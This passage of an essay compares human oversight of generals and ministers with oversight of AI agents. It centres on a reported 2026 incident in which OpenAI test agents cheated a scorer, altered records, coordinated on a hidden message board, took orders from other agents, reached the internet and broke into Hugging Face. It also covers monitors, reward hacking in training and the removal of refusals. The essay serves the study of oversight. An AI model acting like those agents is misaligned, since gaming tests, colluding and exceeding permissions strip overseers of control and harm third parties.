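Independent experts of equal ability are also harder to find for AI. President Bush could compare General Casey's advice with General Keane's. An AI overseer can usually get a second model of similar ability, but it may not be independent of the first. METR relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of the July attack, although copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule it out and was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The model did often adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Bush would have been in a similar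 position if Casey's own staff had been the only people available to review his plan.

### Time to ask

Lloyd George and his colleagues questioned the Admiralty about convoys for six months, but AI agents can do a great deal of harm before their overseers can arrange a meeting. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, an average of about one every 12 seconds.

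But an overseer can usually pause an AI agent to think. A company loses some work by pausing a test, but does not risk defeat as a general would by pausing in the middle of a battle. After the break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Agents could take about 150 more actions in that time at the pace Hugging Face recorded, so OpenAI also hopes to automate the shutdown for severe cases. Pausing is much harder if the agent is itself fighting a war or defending a network against an attack.

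### Punishment and promotion

In Feaver's account, soldiers obey because they fear punishment. Nichols writes that an AI agent has "no career to end", though a commander can still take it off a mission.

The nearest equivalent to dismissal for an AI agent is training. The threat of dismissal gives a general a reason not to act on his wishes, but doesn't change them. Training changes what a model tends to do, and can make its behavior worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. During the run, agents increasingly probed parts of their computer systems that they should not have touched, and training reinforced this. One agent, assigned to recreate a program, obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward, much as an officer might win promotion with an inflated body count.

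Economists often recommend paying for results when nobody can observe effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this idea to AI and illustrates it with a gold mine whose owner can't see whether the miner works hard. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if he doesn't, and hard work raises his chance of finding it from one-third to two-thirds. A miner on a fixed wage has no reason to work hard, so the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for finding gold is enough to make him work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

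The bonus works because the miner can't produce gold without mining it. The agents in July were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which the correct answer to each task is a piece of hidden data. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, so a bonus for results would have rewarded them for work they hadn't done.

The threat of detection did not deter them either. They expected the test's automatic scorer to check their transcripts and fail them for cheating, but they kept cheating and tried to alter the records. Some even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Threatening to penalize agents individually is a weak deterrent if some will accept failure to help the group.

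Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield tentatively suggest another way to use incentives. If human correction burdens a badly aligned agent more than a well-aligned one, an agent's willingness to ask for human input could show which kind it is. But a clever, badly aligned agent might ask often about harmless matters and stay silent about the rest.

### Whether smarter agents cause more trouble

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, doubts that an agent's intelligence is a problem in itself. He was answering the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that capable AI systems would pursue whatever is easy to measure and that people would gradually lose control of society. Hanson treats Christiano's fear as a claim about agency rents, the extra gains agents make because nobody can see everything they know and do.

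Hanson finds it plausible that these gains, and the principal's losses, grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If one agent produces 100 and wastes 10, while a more capable one produces 200 and wastes 20, the principal receives 90 from the first and 180 from the second. More capable agents would make people worse off only if waste grew much faster than output.

Hanson lists many things that economists have found make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. But he says economists have not found that smarter agents are more troublesome, all else equal. Their models usually assume an agent who always reasons perfectly, and the losses in those models are typically modest.

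Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to run the kingdom. He suspects the child would be better off on average with smarter advisers. He therefore thinks that people who expect AI to be radically different should have to show why.

The example is persuasive for a monarch whose throne is safe. But when Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483, his able uncle Richard, who was governing as his protector, took the throne within three months. One case can't settle a claim about averages, but it shows that a child monarch needs someone else who can restrain the adviser. Smarter agents may also be better at hiding what they do and at coordinating, both of which are on Hanson's list. Even if his claim is true with everything else held equal, smarter agents could still be harder to supervise in practice.

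Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that, after searching the literature and consulting economists, they had found only two models in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists usually limit both sides equally or make the principal more capable. In most models, a perfectly rational agent therefore faces a principal who reasons just as well, unlike a child choosing advisers.

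Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A monarch can set penalties for an adviser who steals or idles, but won't think to forbid poison without having heard of it. A model that leaves out unforeseen acts can't provide evidence that they are rare. Carlier and Davidson add that the models assume a court will enforce the contract, and that agency rents don't include what an agent later does with its gains. An adviser could take a normal salary for years and spend it on a private army. They still think new models might show how much AI agents stand to gain.

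Hanson replied that he had only put the burden of argument on those who think AI is different. People can accuse any theory of resting on unproven assumptions, he wrote, and in real life principals are often unaware of what their agents could do. If models that ignore this unawareness explained real relationships badly, economists would have had every reason to build better ones. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the most extreme AI scenarios involve unawareness on a scale not seen in ordinary life, and that this counts somewhat against them. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence.

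### Models of weak principals

A formal model of a threatened ruler already existed when Hanson wrote. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) analyses a ruler's choice of chief minister. A more competent minister can better tell potential plotters apart, which makes him more dangerous to employ. Weak rulers therefore choose mediocre but loyal ministers. Threats don't solve the problem, because a ruler can punish treachery only if he survives it. If punishment would reduce the minister's payoff by 40 and the ruler would survive a quarter of the time, the expected loss is only 10.

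Gehlbach describes a newer model that builds on this one, in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup. It also allows for a ruler who would prefer to manage without a minister.

Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, model an agent who knows of options that the principal has never considered. Under some conditions, the agent does best by leaving the principal unaware, because she then finds it more expensive to steer his choices and lets him keep more of the gains. But if he can later propose new terms, she accepts many of his proposals, and both benefit. A principal can therefore lose from not knowing all the options and still gain from employing the agent.

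*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) identifies a further difference. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable agent makes different decisions from the principal partly because it encounters different problems. Delegation is rational if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent's problems}}[U_{\text{agent}}] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{own problems}}[U_{\text{self}}]$$

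The left side is the average value to the principal of what the agent achieves on the problems it would meet. The right side is the average value of what she would achieve on her own. Suppose she would average 8 by herself, while the agent has access to better opportunities and averages 15 for her despite a moderate goal gap. Then she should delegate. But if one time in a thousand the agent's wider reach leads to a loss of 20,000, its average falls to about −5, and she should do the work herself.

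These models support Hanson on one point, that a principal can gain by employing a smarter agent who isn't fully loyal. But the gain depends on whether she can survive and correct the agent's worst acts. An overseer who doesn't know what those acts might be can't estimate the left side of the inequality.

### What OpenAI expected before the July attack

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out what its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The test's safety therefore depended on whether the agents could escape, which OpenAI could only estimate beforehand. OpenAI says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". It had tested the isolated environment and expected the agents to stay off the internet and away from one another.

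OpenAI had several chances to discover that this was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Did not yet know about the notes |
| Late May | Exchanged more notes and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed examples of both |
| 26–27 June | Gained control of a shared internal service | Staff followed an alert to the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
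| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Repaired it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Followed a new alert and identified its own agents as the attackers |

The agents began with difficult or impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board during the attack. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it.

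They also developed something like a military staff. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Agents agreed on words for asking the rest to wait or for blocking a proposal. This coordination let them do things that METR thinks none could have done alone. An overseer who correctly judged what each agent could do would still have underestimated what they could do together.

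Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's systems led its staff to the agents' activity. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

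Specialists had misjudged the agents too. One of the outside investigators followed the official report with a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

But ignorance of what the agents could do explains only part of the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI saw several of the signs but did not act on them. People at the company knew about the message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate its significance. Israeli officers had similarly dismissed the sergeant who warned them about Hamas. Better communication inside OpenAI might have prevented the attack even if nobody had foreseen how far the agents could go.

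Closer supervision might also have worked. OpenAI had systems that monitor agents' written reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has used the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A different attack by more careful agents might be harder to recognise.

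### Running the same case again

Someone overseeing an AI agent can rerun the same case under different conditions, which nobody can do with Johnson's bombing rules. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often its models try to compromise their surroundings while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT.

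Repeating a test is less useful for catching rare acts that spread from one agent to others. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would leave a note for other agents. An overseer who runs 100 separate tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing this. If the overseer then launches 20,000 agents, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one leaves a note, and many others may answer it. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed how they divided the work. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

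### Complete records

Ministers learn about a campaign mostly from what officers choose to report. Software can record an agent's messages and actions as they happen, so OpenAI could later trace the first note to 12 May. Nobody has a comparable record of what every officer in the Admiralty said about convoys.

A record can help prevent a problem only if someone examines it in time, and even good records have gaps. METR's transcripts were missing some of the agents' activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. The transcripts also didn't include times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Agents had also exchanged some files through outside services.

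Even a complete record of an AI agent's actions would not explain why it took them. Rauba and colleagues note that an agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are very hard to interpret. They also expect its reasoning to become harder to follow if future models stop reasoning in words. An officer's motives can be just as obscure, but his overseers can draw on long experience of other people.

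### Questioning copies separately

Police question suspects separately so that they can't agree on a story. An overseer can do the same with two copies of an AI agent, and neither will remember what the other said. If their accounts of the same act are incompatible, at least one is wrong.

Agreement between copies of an AI agent is much weaker evidence. Two copies with the same parameters may make the same mistake or tell the same lie without any contact, so by Goldman's rule the second account may add little. A fresh copy is also a poor witness, because it has no memory of the event and can only interpret the record. An overseer may learn more by giving each copy a different part of the evidence and asking it to predict the rest, since the copies can't make those predictions just by repeating a shared story.

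The copies also have to work separately. In July some agents found others working on the same task and formed what METR calls "exact task teams". An overseer who treated those agents' answers as independent would have counted one group's opinion several times.

### Commanding AI agents as subordinates

Nichols thinks the military should apply more of its experience with soldiers to AI agents. In War on the Rocks, he argues that the Defense Department should command agents as subordinates instead of using them as tools. Officers would test agents on real missions, give them clear aims and limits, and let them act on these even when cut off from their commander. Soldiers call this form of loose supervision mission command.

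His argument is strongest on responsibility. Since nobody can punish an agent, he would make the officer who sends it on a mission answer for everything it does, including orders it gives to other agents. Each unit would keep records of its missions, the tasks agents assigned and every human intervention. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives a legal reason to take his argument seriously, since it counts delegation to sub-agents among the enduring problems of agency, along with information, authority and loyalty.

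In the July attack, agents followed instructions from other agents that had no authority to give them. Of 30 agents METR sampled, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the same coordinating agent. According to OpenAI, another agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but when a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission. Soldiers learn early who has the authority to give them orders, and OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from agents that lack it.

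Mission command also requires the commander to control the force. That control is less secure with an AI agent than with an army, because an outside supplier can withdraw the agent. Nichols wants units to run models on their own equipment where they can, because an agent on a company's servers answers to the company as well as to the unit. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) similarly argues that civilian agencies often have to accept terms set by outside suppliers, whereas the standard economic model assumes one principal who sets the terms.

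Nichols's experience is limited evidence for his plan. Since 2023 he has run AI agents from his basement as a hobby, and dozens of them now look for underpriced computer hardware. He acknowledges that nobody audits him and does not claim that the results carry over to combat. He also removes some of the refusals that companies train into their models, then tests the models again before using them. Refusals can block legitimate military work, but in July they were among the few restraints left once OpenAI had stopped watching closely. Some agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical".

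He proposes that about six officers each lead a unit of AI agents for a year, supported by a small human staff. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use lethal force. The trial could produce much better evidence than he can get in his basement, especially if some units checked their agents' plans during missions while others judged only the results. It would need safeguards that don't depend on the agents' obedience, since an officer who is still learning what an agent can do may not know which orders to give it.
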